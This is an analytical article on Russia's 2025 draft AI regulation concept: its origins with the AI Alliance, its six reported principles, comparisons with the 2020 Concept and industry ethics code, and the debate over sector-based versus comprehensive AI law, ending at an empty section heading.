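# Russia's 2025 draft Concept for Developing AI Regulation until 2030

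## Where the draft came from and how it was prepared

The draft Concept for Developing AI Regulation until 2030 ("the draft") is a Russian policy document on how the state should write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). It became public in August 2025. On 20 August, the news site www1.ru reported that Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media ("the ministry", or Mintsifry in Russian) had prepared it with the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies. According to the report, the draft contains principles for future regulation but proposes no specific legislation. Its predecessor, a 2020 concept on AI and robotics, expired at the end of 2024.

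Neither a public copy of the draft nor an act approving it has been found. Its contents are known from short press summaries and from *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), an article by three employees of Sberbank, a large Russian bank that also develops AI.

### What a concept is

In Russian rule-making, a concept (*kontseptsiya*) sets aims and principles for rules that officials will write later. It puts no duties on companies or citizens. The draft's predecessor, the Russian Government's *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), below "the 2020 Concept", opens with Government Order No. 2129-r of 19 August 2020, which put it into effect. In the order, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the text, instructed federal executive bodies and the space corporation Roscosmos to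 be guided by it when they make policy and regulations in their own fields, and gave those concerned three months to send the Ministry of Economic Development proposals for carrying it out.

The National Strategy for AI, which President Vladimir Putin approved by Decree No. 490 in October 2019, ranks above the Government's 2020 Concept. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes the Strategy as a set of goals for 2024 and 2030 that should make Russia a leading AI power. In the Concept, the Government worked out what these goals meant for regulation. It borrowed the Strategy's definitions and named the Strategy's paragraph 49, on AI regulation, as one of the main reference points. The lawyer Daneliya, in *Development of AI regulations in Russia*, lists both documents among the acts that define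 objectives and directions for AI.

Binding rules come from statutes and government resolutions rather than from concepts. A statute, or federal law, goes through parliament and can create rights and duties for everyone. A government resolution (*postanovlenie*) can also contain binding rules, often on details that a statute leaves to the Government. Driverless cars show how these levels relate. In the 2020 Concept, the Government called for experimental legal regimes, or regulatory sandboxes, in which named participants may test a technology under relaxed rules for a set time. Federal Law No. 258-FZ supplied the legal mechanism, and Resolution No. 309 of March 2022 then opened a sandbox for a Yandex company. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the company may test its vehicles on public roads at specific locations in Moscow and elsewhere.

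### The 2020 Concept

A different ministry, the Ministry of Economic Development, wrote the earlier document and sent it to the Cabinet, according to Gustova's *The Russian Federation has created a concept for the regulation*. Mishustin announced its approval at a government meeting. ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020) reports him saying that it was meant to improve regulation so that AI and robotics could develop, and to remove barriers in fields from medicine to space, provided the technologies were safe for people.

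The text itself states the aims in more legal terms. The Government wanted to define the main approaches to changing Russian regulation so that companies could create and use AI across the economy, while protecting citizens' rights and state security. It also wanted to prepare for basic legal rules on AI and identify existing legal obstacles. The priority at that stage was to encourage the technology, and using AI was not in itself to be a reason for restricting anyone.

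Gustova describes a document in five blocks. General provisions come first, followed by questions that cut across sectors (data, legal liability, exports), then rules for particular fields such as medicine, transport, industry and space. Financial support and the steps for putting the concept into practice make up the rest. Neznamov and colleagues cut the material differently, by the legislative work it called for:

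- removing administrative barriers;
- bringing AI systems into civil-law transactions;
- improving the circulation of data;
- setting up sandboxes.

The passages on data and liability show how specific a concept gets. Neither contains a rule that a court could apply. The Government observed that Russian information law was mostly about confidentiality and the protection of personal data. It wanted developers to have safe access to more data, including data collected by state bodies and medical organisations, with safeguards such as anonymisation for personal data. It saw no need for radical change to liability, but asked for further work on who should answer for harm by highly autonomous systems, and mentioned insurance and compensation funds as possible ways to pay victims. The Government also said it was leaving some of the most disputed questions open for further discussion.

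The 2020 Concept expired on 31 December 2024. By then, according to Neznamov and colleagues, more than half of its provisions had been carried out. The figure is hard to check because they give no count of the provisions and no method for deciding when one was complete. Two of their examples, however, are laws that clearly answer requests in the Concept, at least in part. A July 2024 law obliges sandbox participants to insure their liability for harm and provides for a commission to look into each case. An August 2024 law lets the ministry require holders of personal data to anonymise the data and upload it to a state system, where approved users can work with it.

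Their leading example, the sandbox law (No. 258-FZ), is weaker. It dates from 31 July 2020, nineteen days before the Government approved the concept that it supposedly carried out. Presumably officials were working on the two in parallel. The law belongs to the same policy, but it is poor evidence that the concept caused anything. Some work was also unfinished. The liability rules of 2024 apply only to sandboxes, and a federal law on highly automated vehicles was still a draft when the Sberbank authors wrote.

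Pashchenko (2026) gives a less generous assessment of existing regulation in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*, an article on the AI bill that the ministry published in March 2026. He writes that AI regulation in Russia rests on the 2019 decree and, in part, on a 2020 law about an AI experiment in Moscow. He says an institutional approach to regulating AI began to take shape only in mid-2025, and he points to a new Centre for AI Development under the Government. The two assessments differ partly because they count different things. Neznamov and colleagues include medical software rules, data law and recommender systems, all of which affect AI, while Pashchenko looks for law about AI as such, of which there was little.

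### Why the Government needed a new one

The simplest reason for a new concept was that the 2020 Concept expired in December 2024. The national programme "Digital Economy", which was supposed to deliver the Concept and under which the 2020 order had told agencies to submit their proposals, ended the same month. A new national project on the data economy, running to 2030, replaced the programme. The consultancy Kesarev, in *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), describes the AI part of that project as built around "catch-up development", and as partly a response to the sanctions, export restrictions, lost investment and emigration of skilled staff that followed February 2022.

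The goals also changed in February 2024, when the President amended the National Strategy so heavily that several parts were new. Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas for regulatory work in the amended version, compared with nine in the original. Much of the added work is about giving developers access to data, mainly by anonymising it (health data included). The amended Strategy also covers large generative models, which produce text or images, for the first time. It calls for removing unjustified restrictions on developing and using them, setting clear limits to their developers' responsibility, and creating conditions in which developers can train them on large amounts of data.

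The amendment also added ten definitions, among them "large foundation model", "large generative model" and "trustworthy AI". The 2020 Concept took its vocabulary from the 2019 version of the Strategy, which had none of these terms. Extending the Concept's deadline would have left ministries with guidance based on nine areas of work and older definitions. The Sberbank authors give three grounds for a new text: the expiry, the changes in AI regulation since 2020, and the updated national objectives.

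### Who wrote the draft

Sources differ on who prepared the draft. Neznamov and colleagues write that the AI Alliance prepared an updated concept based on proposals from sectoral organisations. According to www1.ru, it is the ministry's draft, developed jointly with the Alliance. *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025), dated 25 August, names only the ministry.

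These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. The Sberbank authors report that the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), the ministry and ANO Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that links business and the state, all discussed the Alliance's text. They last record consulting a web source on 28 July 2025, which suggests that these discussions came before the press reports of August. Most likely, companies and sector bodies sent in proposals, the Alliance turned them into a text, and the ministry then took over that text as its own. No source describes the handover or shows how much the ministry rewrote. However, the Sberbank authors, who give the Alliance the most credit, work for a company with a leading role in it.

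Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance. The AI Alliance (2026) describes its members as Russia's leading technology and industrial companies and its job as speeding up the adoption of AI across the economy. Several members build AI models. For example, according to the Alliance, T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank, has models including T-Pro 2.1, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and T-Lite, with 7 billion.

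Because the draft began with the Alliance, it started from the concerns of large firms. As developers, these companies would carry many of the duties that a strict law might impose, and they want data to train on. As users of AI in banking or industry, they want to know who pays when a system causes harm. The details of a law can also determine whether it covers their models. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law on large foundation models passed by parliament in July 2026 covers models with at least one billion parameters, and both T-Pro and T-Lite are well above that threshold. The Alliance's members do not necessarily oppose regulation. Neznamov and colleagues cite official surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023.

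Such a beginning is not unusual in Russia. In 2016 Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru, put forward a bill on "smart robots". In 2017 a research centre proposed a model convention on AI and robotics, and in 2018 the law firm Dentons studied the problem for a body at the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology companies. The Government had encouraged the practice in its 2020 Concept, writing that developers and research organisations should take an active part in the expert work on AI regulation.

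The draft's closest precedent is the Alliance's code of ethics for AI. The Alliance wrote the code with support from the Ministry of Economic Development and the Government's Analytical Center, then took it to a round table at the Federation Council (AI Alliance, *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council*, 2021). Pashchenko treats the code as partly achieving the industry's idea of self-regulation. The draft followed a similar path through some of the same institutions. But the code commits only the companies that sign it, while a concept, once the Government approves it, guides the ministries that write rules for everybody, including firms outside the Alliance and people who had no say in the text.

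### The consultation in August 2025

When the draft became public, www1.ru reported that experts were discussing it and that consultations were under way with industries that actively use AI. The ministry was then to send it for interdepartmental approval, in which other interested government bodies review a document and raise objections. If the draft followed the same route as its predecessor, the last step would be a Government order.

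It is unclear who the experts were, because the August reports do not name a working group or any members. The reports also do not mention consumer organisations or other representatives of the public, but they are only a few sentences long and could easily have left them out. The only outside participants on record are companies, sector bodies and unnamed experts. This matters somewhat because the 2020 Concept, which the draft is meant to succeed, was supposed to balance the interests of developers against those of citizens and consumers.

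The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had a working group on AI at the time. The group had members from several parties and had started in the spring of 2025, after a separate AI bill went out for public discussion in February. In early August, Kesarev expected the group's first substantive results that autumn. The ministry was therefore consulting on principles for future laws while members of parliament were already working on a law.

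## The principles the draft proposed

Two press reports list the draft's principles. According to www1.ru, they are a human-centred approach, trust in AI, technological sovereignty, respect for autonomy and free will, a ban on harm, and the prevention of "anthropomorphization". *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* gives the same list, but specifies the autonomy and free will "of an individual" and a ban on harm "to a person".

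Neither report defines any of the six principles. Older Russian documents, mainly the 2020 Concept and the AI Alliance's code of ethics, come closest to defining them, but the ministry may have meant something else by the same words. The reports also do not name anyone who commented on the draft in August 2025. The second cites unnamed experts who said that AI needs regulation but that the form of regulation may vary.

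### What each principle would mean for a lawmaker

In the 2020 Concept, the Government described a "human-oriented approach" in which the ultimate goal of AI development is to protect the rights and freedoms that Russian and international law guarantee, and to raise citizens' welfare and quality of life. A lawmaker who follows this principle would judge a bill by its effect on people, and would not count faster AI adoption as a success in itself.

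Respect for autonomy and free will concerns who decides. A health app that steers users towards better food by hiding the other options may improve their welfare by helping them live longer, but it takes away a choice, and they may not know it. To protect autonomy, a lawmaker could give people a right to know when they are dealing with AI, or a right to refuse it. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), published a month before the draft became public, recommended that financial firms tell clients when they are interacting with AI and let them decline. According to www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact* (2026), the ministry later worked on a bill that would require companies to switch clients to a human operator on request. In October 2026, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that Talia Khabrieva, who directs the Government's institute of legislation and comparative law, had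 proposed a firmer rule for the state, under which AI would not take decisions in public administration at all.

People's trust in a system is distinct from its safety, and patients may well trust a diagnostic program that is often wrong. In the 2020 Concept, the Government called the public's lack of trust one of the main obstacles to wider use of AI. It attributed this distrust to the growing autonomy of the systems, weaker human control and decisions that are not fully transparent. A lawmaker who accepts this account would work on explanations, human oversight and independent testing, so that people have good reason to trust AI.

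But Russian officials also use "trusted" for a status the state gives a system. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) describes the bill the ministry published in March 2026, which required "trusted" models to meet government standards of safety and quality and to process data only inside Russia. A lawmaker who read the principle this way would set up a register and decide which models to admit. That could help buyers who cannot test a model themselves, but where a model processes data has little to do with whether it gives good answers. The law firm Denuo (2026) reports that the text the State Duma adopted in July 2026 no longer included the "trusted" category.

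The Government's 2020 Concept defined technological sovereignty as a necessary level of Russian independence in AI and robotics, taking into account import substitution, the policy of replacing foreign products with domestic ones. Lawmakers can pursue this by paying Russian developers, favoring their products in state purchasing, or restricting foreign products, the option that burdens users the most.

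Sovereignty overlaps with security because a foreign supplier can cut off access. But a Russian model can still leak data, and a foreign model can be quite secure if it runs on an isolated Russian server. As Pashchenko points out, the ministry's explanatory note to the March 2026 bill lists the security of the individual, society and the state as one aim and technological sovereignty as another. His discussion of security covers privacy, discriminatory decisions by algorithms, manipulation of public opinion and threats to communications infrastructure. For most of these, the developer's nationality matters less than how the system works and who controls it.

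The effect of the ban on harm, one of the six principles, depends heavily on its wording. The 2020 Concept says that, as a general rule, the state should restrict AI systems that can purposefully harm people on their own initiative. In the Alliance's code, companies promise not to let anyone use AI for the purpose of causing harm. Both versions cover purposeful harm, but much of the harm that AI could do in medicine or transport is accidental, such as a missed tumour. The reported wording of the draft is not limited to purposeful harm. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all medical software, since all of it sometimes makes mistakes. A lawmaker would have to choose between banning harmful purposes and requiring developers to keep accidents rare, and the second option requires someone to decide how rare is enough.

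Anthropomorphising something means attributing human qualities to it. The principle could be about products, and lead to rules against chatbots that claim to have feelings or pass for a person. It could also be about the law itself, and mean that courts should never treat AI as a legal person or let a company shift the blame onto its software. The reported phrase fits both readings. On the product reading, the principle is close to respect for autonomy, because a machine that seems human may influence people more easily. But respect for autonomy concerns the effect on users' choices, and a rule against anthropomorphisation could apply to a human-like product that has no such effect.

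### What is carried over and what is new

The obvious comparison for the draft is AI Alliance Russia's code of ethics, which large Russian companies signed in October 2021. An English edition, *AI Ethics Code* (2023), covers only civilian AI and only matters that law does not already regulate. A company that joins should appoint an ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months. A commission keeps the public register of members. Membership may count when a company seeks support measures, which gives companies a mild incentive to join. According to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*, more than 900 organisations had signed by 2025, including over 50 international companies and some government bodies.

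The table compares the draft's six principles with those in the code and in the 2020 Concept.

| Reported principle of the draft | 2020 Concept | AI Ethics Code |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred approach | Yes, as a "human-oriented approach" | Yes, as the basic ethical principle |
| Trust in technology | Not a principle, but lack of trust appears as a main obstacle | Not a principle, but companies should work to raise public trust |
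| Technological sovereignty | Yes | No |
| Autonomy and free will | Only in part: human control, and no unlawful manipulation | Yes, under almost the same name |
| Ban on harm | Yes, for harm on the system's own initiative | Yes, for purposeful harm |
| Preventing anthropomorphisation | No | No |

The 2019 National Strategy also listed sovereignty among its principles, together with human rights, security and transparency, so this principle has its roots in state policy. The wording on autonomy is much closer to the Alliance's code. Under the code, developers who sign should consider early whether a system could damage people's cognitive abilities, and should not purposely build systems that do. The code also defines the human-centred approach more broadly than the 2020 Concept, adding the preservation of moral, spiritual and cultural values and of national traditions to rights and freedoms.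 If the ministry meant the code's version, protecting traditions could easily restrict what individuals choose to do.

The draft makes trust a principle, whereas in 2020 it was a problem for regulation to solve. The change probably stems from the 2024 amendments to the National Strategy, which Neznamov and colleagues report added a section on introducing trustworthy AI.

Anthropomorphisation is the one really new principle, though the subject was already familiar to the Alliance. AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024) covers 42 ethical questions, including whether it is acceptable to create digital imitations of people, whether it is ethical to form emotional attachments to AI, and whether an AI should apologise in public if it offends someone. Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission for the code and is the first author of the Sberbank article on the draft, edited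 the book. These questions are mostly about products, which makes it somewhat more likely that the principle is about products too.

The press lists omit some principles from the 2020 Concept, which had ten principles of regulation and five ethical norms. The missing ones include the first of the ten, that regulation should chiefly stimulate the technology, as well as support for competition and a balance between the interests of developers and consumers. If the ministry dropped these, the change would be significant, but journalists may have left them out to summarize the draft in one sentence.

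### Two hard cases

The following examples are invented. In the first, a company offers a companion chatbot with a human name and face. The chatbot tells a lonely user that it is her friend and that it missed her while she was away.

Read strictly, the principle on anthropomorphisation would ban this product, because the company sells an imitation of friendship. A milder rule could allow the friendly manner but forbid the chatbot from saying it missed her, or require regular reminders that she is talking to software. If she is an adult who knows what the chatbot is and enjoys the conversations, a ban overrides her choice. But if the company has tuned the chatbot to make her feel guilty whenever she tries to leave, her decision to stay is less free than it looks. Respect for autonomy therefore supports a rule against particular techniques better than a rule against human-like chatbots in general.

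The older documents would do little here. The 2020 Concept ruled out only unlawful manipulation, so another law would first have to make the technique illegal. Under the code, companies should make sure users know they are dealing with AI where this affects human rights or critical areas of life, and should let them end the interaction. The chatbot could do both and still act as her friend for years. A principle on anthropomorphisation could fill this gap, and some Russian experts now see a need for one. In July 2026 the legal news agency RAPSI reported that Elina Sidorenko, a member of the presidential human rights council, had warned about manipulation by human-like companion robots. She argued that Chinese robots that imitate care and read emotions have turned digital intimacy into a legal problem.

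In the second hypothetical case, a Russian company sells hospitals a service that helps doctors read scans. The service runs on a foreign open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The patients' data stays in Russia. The best Russian alternative misses more tumours.

The foreign model fits the principle of harm prevention better, but the Russian one fits sovereignty better. Which model fits the principle of trust depends on what "trust" means. Doctors who have compared the two would trust the foreign model more, and Russian specialists can test it as much as they like. But they cannot tell from the parameters alone what data it was trained on, and an official who wants a "trusted" model may object to that. The foreign developer cannot take back a model that the company has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions, so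 the company would still depend on it, though less than with an online service.

Russia already controls the safety of such products. Software that counts as a medical product needs state registration, and Neznamov and colleagues mention 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine. That system covers safety and quality, so sovereignty would be an additional test, and a service could meet the existing requirements but still fail it. Such a test is a realistic prospect, since the March 2026 bill was to limit foreign models in medicine, as www1.ru (2026) reported. Under the law of July 2026, the Government can decide when only models with "sovereign" or "national" status may run, according to Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*.

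A ranking of the principles would help to settle the case. In its 2020 Concept, the Government ranked human wellbeing and safety above the other aims of developing and using AI. Under that rule, the hospitals would keep the foreign model as long as it was safer. An official could reply that independence also protects patients, because a country without its own models may be left with outdated ones, and that the rule gives no way to weigh patients today against patients in ten years. Nobody has reported whether the draft contains any ranking. Both press lists begin with the human-centred approach, but the order in a news item is weak evidence of priority.

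### Can principles without duties change anything?

One could object that none of this matters, because a company cannot break a principle that gives it no duties. The code of ethics gives this objection some support. In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog complained that the code's wording was too vague to follow, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. Her example was the clause on human supervision of AI "where reasonably applicable", which a company can sign while changing very little.

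A concept is meant for ministries rather than companies, and its principles work if they affect what those ministries put in a bill or leave out. Technological sovereignty was one principle among many in 2020, and by March 2026 it was a stated aim of a bill with restrictions on foreign models. A principle can therefore turn into rules, although sanctions pushed policy in the same direction and the documents may have had little influence. The ban on harm has had less consistent results. Chernovol (2026) notes that the July 2026 law does not cover small but potentially high-risk systems.

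Lawmakers can also write a principle into law too literally. The March 2026 bill listed respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values as a principle. Meduza reports that the Association of European Businesses objected that notions such as "the strong family" are not legal categories and cannot be used to decide whether a model may enter the market. The legal scholar Yulia Kharitonova says that principles for developing AI do not fully coincide with legal principles, and that lawyers are still discussing how to turn the ethical ones into law. This work has hardly begun for anthropomorphisation. Before a ministry could enforce a rule against it, someone would have to decide whether giving a chatbot a human name and a warm voice breaks the rule.

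## Regulating by risk without a comprehensive AI law

Under risk-based regulation, the rules for a use of AI depend on how likely it is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. A program that recommends films would face few rules or none, while one that steers a truck would face many. Russian ministers, legislators and central bankers all say they want risk-based rules, but they disagree about whether this requires a comprehensive AI law, meaning one statute that sets duties for AI across all sectors.

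### Two forms of risk-based regulation

EU legislators wrote the risk classes into a single statute, the AI Act, which Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, describe in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*. The Act prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those for social scoring or manipulating behaviour, and lets developers of low-risk systems regulate themselves. High-risk systems fall in between. A company works out which class its system belongs to, and the class determines the company's duties.

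A country can also regulate by risk without general risk classes. The ministry in charge of each sector adds restrictions where it expects serious harm. For example, health officials write rules for diagnostic software, and transport officials do so for driverless trucks. Where no ministry has acted, only ordinary law applies.

The draft seems to take the sector-by-sector form, though the evidence is thin. Neznamov and colleagues write that it takes a "hybrid approach", which they explain as developing principles and standards for the sectors where AI is used. Two press reports, www1.ru (2025) and *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies*, do not mention risk classes, prohibited systems or a method for assessing risk. The only reported element related to risk is the ban on harm. EU-style risk classes would have been the most newsworthy part of the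 document, so the ministry probably did not propose them. It may well have included a general clause on risk, as the Government did in 2020.

Neznamov and colleagues at Sberbank call the Russian model "horizontal", meaning that it covers all sectors. Most writers use that word for a single law that applies across sectors, like the EU's. Neznamov and colleagues also use it this way when they write that the world is cautious about "universal horizontal legislation". "Sector by sector" describes Russia's approach more plainly. Russian policy documents also call for a "comprehensive system" of AI regulation, meaning a full set of laws, standards and codes, which a country can have without a comprehensive law.

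### The risk clause of 2020

The 2020 Concept allowed restrictive rules where the use of AI "carries an objectively high risk of harm" to the people involved, to human rights, or to the interests of society and the state. When deciding on a particular rule, officials were to weigh the size and probability of the possible harm against the technology's expected benefit, and to consider what could reduce the risk.

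The comparison with benefits can change the decision. Suppose a diagnostic program misses some tumours but helps doctors find more of them overall. An official who looked only at harm might ban it, while one who followed the 2020 clause would probably let hospitals use it and ask for a doctor to check the results. The weakness is that the official has to guess at both the harms and the benefits, and the company selling the program usually knows more about both.

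The Concept states its threshold for restricting AI in two different ways. The principle includes human rights, but a later passage allows regulatory limits only where there is a high risk to people's life and health. A ministry could therefore restrict a hiring program that rejects women under the principle but not under the later passage, because the program violates women's rights without endangering anyone's life or health. The Concept is stricter about defence and state security, and rules out any AI that clearly threatens them, with no requirement to weigh the benefits.

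Two other passages made a comprehensive law unlikely before 2024. The Government advised against a single legal definition of AI for all sectors, because medicine and transport, for example, might need different ones. A comprehensive law would be difficult to write without a common definition, which determines whom the law covers. The Government also wanted mandatory certification only in exceptional cases, and never before the relevant standards existed.

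### The rival bill in the State Duma

By contrast, the February 2025 bill, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia", defined AI for all sectors and sorted systems by their level of potential risk. According to Buryaga and colleagues, a working group of legal scholars, experts and people from the IT market wrote the bill, and a State Duma working group discussed it that spring.

The bill would have banned developing or operating systems with an "unacceptable" risk. Buryaga and colleagues say these systems threaten the security of individuals, society or the state and violate fundamental rights. That definition is much vaguer than a ban on a named practice such as social scoring. Almost any system that handles personal data could threaten somebody's security if the data leaked, so the scope of the ban would have depended heavily on the officials who applied it.

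The bill also specified who would be liable for harm, which the draft's reported principles leave open. Developers and operators would have been liable for harm to life, health or property, and operators of high-risk systems would have had to buy insurance. According to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?*, the bill would also have made state certification mandatory. Under its copyright rule, a person who made an essential creative contribution to a work produced with AI would have owned it, and otherwise the system's operator would have.

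Unnamed experts told the site that hasty and strict regulation could hold back a key technology. Andrey Svintsov, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, proposed starting with mandatory labels on AI content. This rule would not need risk classes, and parliament could pass it without settling the rest of the bill. The law of July 2026 came from a different bill and, as Denuo notes, has no liability provisions.

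### What the hybrid approach consists of

Neznamov and colleagues trace the draft's hybrid approach to a September 2023 government meeting, where Prime Minister Mishustin's cabinet discussed making Russia a comfortable jurisdiction for developing safe AI. In their account, the approach combines legislation with technical standards and ethics.

The legislation consists of sector laws, some of which cover AI without naming it. Since 2023, for example, websites that use algorithms to recommend content have had to tell users so and publish an explanation of how the algorithms work. They also may not use the algorithms in ways that violate people's rights. These duties are binding whether or not the algorithm counts as AI.

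Where an existing law blocks a new technology, the Government can open an experimental legal regime. Sixteen were running in mid-2025, mostly in transport and health. Buryaga and colleagues count 13 that concern unmanned vehicles, so the mechanism has been used mainly for vehicles, although about 50 subtypes of technology are eligible. Among other exemptions, participants may process anonymised personal data without consent.

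Some exemptions fit poorly with the idea of regulating by risk. AI-assisted care inside an experimental regime is exempt from health law's requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council, so patients lose a check at the stage when doctors know least about the technology. The 2024 amendments introduced compulsory insurance and commissions, but these help patients only after something has gone wrong.

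Technical standards cover details that a statute would leave out, such as how to measure the robustness of a neural network. A national committee, TC 164, has worked on them since 2019, and its programme for 2021–2024 listed 131 standards to develop. Some are provisional and lapse after three years unless confirmed in practice, which suits a fast-moving technology. Others are adapted translations of international standards. A standard usually binds a company only if a law or a contract refers to it.

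Certification can show that a product meets these standards. Neznamov and colleagues report that Russia has no mandatory certification for AI, but that the federal standards agency has registered a voluntary scheme, Intellimetrics, which tests whether an algorithm performs as advertised. The scheme helps careful buyers more than it protects the public, because companies with good products have a reason to apply but those with bad products don't have to.

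Ethics codes are the least binding part of the approach, and their influence depends on who backs them. The Bank of Russia's July 2025 code is advisory, but in a consultation paper that November, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), the Bank said it would monitor whether financial firms follow the recommendations. Banks are likely to take its advice seriously because it supervises them.

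### Driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles have been through most of these parts. In its 2020 Concept, the Government noted that getting highly automated vehicles onto public roads was complicated, and that no procedure existed for levels 4 and 5, at which the vehicle can drive without a human ready to take over. A company with a working driverless car therefore had no legal way to use it fully.

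The Government opened three experimental regimes in 2022. In the first, according to Neznamov and colleagues, Yandex's cars normally need a test driver in a front seat. They may run with nobody inside only in the new town of Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre, where a human operator sets the route and controls the car remotely. Another lets six companies test driverless trucks and related infrastructure for three years on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg and two other roads.

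This is a fairly pure form of risk-based regulation. Officials looked at particular vehicles on particular roads instead of placing driverless cars in a general risk class, and they tightened the conditions where a failure would be more dangerous.

The softer instruments add less. A 2022 national standard covers AI systems for road vehicles, and a developer could have its software certified voluntarily. The AI Alliance's code has a clause on human supervision, but it changes little here because the terms of the experiment already specify who supervises the car.

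In mid-2025 Russia still had no permanent law on highly automated vehicles. The 2020 Concept had called for successful experiments to end in ordinary legislation, but the federal bill was still in preparation more than three years after the first experimental regime opened. Firms outside the experiments had to wait, however safe their cars were. Regulation of medical software moved much faster. In August 2020 the Government complained in the Concept that AI systems had no suitable registration procedure, and in November it approved one. Health officials could amend an existing system for registering medical products, whereas transport officials had to start from rules that assumed a human driver.

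### The case against a comprehensive law

The usual argument for this patchwork has three premises of unequal strength: AI changes too fast for a general law, existing law deals with most harm, and strict rules would slow an industry trying to catch up.

Buryaga and colleagues argue that no single framework law could currently cover so many different technologies. They quote two other scholars who doubt that anyone can regulate "things whose operating principles are not fully understood". Pashchenko thinks Russia needs an AI law, but he expects law always to lag behind the technology. He gives the example of AI agents, which came into mass use only in 2025.

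This is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute. It is weaker against rules about outcomes, because a duty to compensate an injured person does not become outdated when a new model appears. Sector rules also become outdated, and the five-year wait for a law on driverless vehicles shows that they can be slow to arrive. Parliament can also pass a short law and leave the details to the Government, which can change them more easily, but this creates uncertainty. Pashchenko complains that the ministry's bill of March 2026 named a risk-based approach but set no risk levels, so each authority would have had to work out what the phrase meant.

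The claim that existing law covers most harm goes back to the 2020 Concept. In it, the Government left liability largely unchanged and wrote that Russian law generally already contained product safety requirements. The Bank of Russia takes a similar view of finance. In its November 2025 paper, it kept the "risk-oriented and technologically neutral" approach it had announced in 2023. Under a technologically neutral approach, a bank has the same duties whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The Bank found that most financial regulators worldwide take the same approach and prefer recommendations to binding AI rules.

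This argument is convincing for banks, because the Bank of Russia already licenses and inspects them and so can regulate their use of AI lightly. But a companion chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving has no such supervisor. It is not a medical product or a financial service, and the harm it does may not break any existing rule. A sector-by-sector approach leaves such gaps unless someone is responsible for finding them.

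Government documents also show gaps inside the regulated sectors. In 2020 the Government wrote that responsibility for harm to patients was unclear, because no law listed the cases in which AI may take part in a medical decision. It added that companies could insure AI systems only at an unreasonable price, or not at all. Neznamov and colleagues list several instructions the President gave between 2021 and 2023 to settle liability for harm caused by AI. The repetition suggests that the existing rules were not enough. The 2024 insurance duty still applies only inside the experimental regimes.

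The official position also contains some tension. In May 2025, www1.ru reported on a draft government reply to a bill that would have increased penalties for crimes committed with AI. The Government called the bill premature because AI needs a systematic approach and isolated changes may cause legal uncertainty. But sector-by-sector regulation consists largely of isolated changes. One could answer that criminal law applies everywhere and so needs more care than a rule for one sector, such as trucking. Even so, a supporter of a comprehensive law could use the same reasoning.

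The economic premise has the most political weight. Kesarev notes that Russia does not present itself as a global front-runner in AI. www1.ru reported in March 2026 that the authorities fear too many restrictions would push companies and specialists abroad, since Russia is only about 2% of the world market. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of the Bank of Russia, called overregulation the main current AI risk, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wanted general concepts in law and support for Russian models, but objected to detailed restrictions written before people understand the risks.

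The fear that strict rules will drive specialists away is reasonable, but the evidence for it is poor. www1.ru says this has already happened in the EU and China, without giving figures. China is a strange example, because strict rules have evidently not stopped its companies from building Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which the Bank of Russia's paper lists among the open models available on the world market. However, China's enormous home market gives developers who dislike the rules more reason to stay than developers in Russia have.

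Russian developers seem less worried about regulation than the officials who speak for them. Neznamov and colleagues at Sberbank cite official surveys in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle had fallen to 22% by 2023. A government AI centre ran the 2023 survey with a state-linked polling organisation, and Neznamov and colleagues do not give its sample size or margin of error. If the figures are roughly right, most developers have bigger problems than regulation, and loosening the rules further would not help them much.

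But the developers were judging the rules they had, which were mild. The fall may even mean that the soft approach was working. We cannot tell from the survey how they would have reacted to state certification, a ban on "unacceptable" systems and compulsory insurance, so it is better evidence against further deregulation than for a strict law.

Kazakhstan is a more direct test because it adopted a general AI law in November 2025 despite having a smaller market than Russia. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, explains that the law sorts systems into three risk levels by their effect on the security of users, society and the state. Owners do most of the classifying. This keeps the state's costs low and lets companies start quickly, but it also gives owners a reason to choose too low a risk level.

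A system counts as minimal risk if its disruption or shutdown would hardly affect its users, and as medium risk if this could make their work less effective or cause them moral or material damage. This is a sensible measure of how much people depend on a system, but a poor measure of the harm it does when it works as intended. For example, an outage of a program that quietly rejects job applicants over fifty would harm few users and might help the applicants. Kazakhstan's choice shows that a country with a small AI industry can adopt a comprehensive law. After only a year, it is hard to judge whether the law protects people or drives developers away.

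## From the draft to the AI law of July 2026

### What became of the draft

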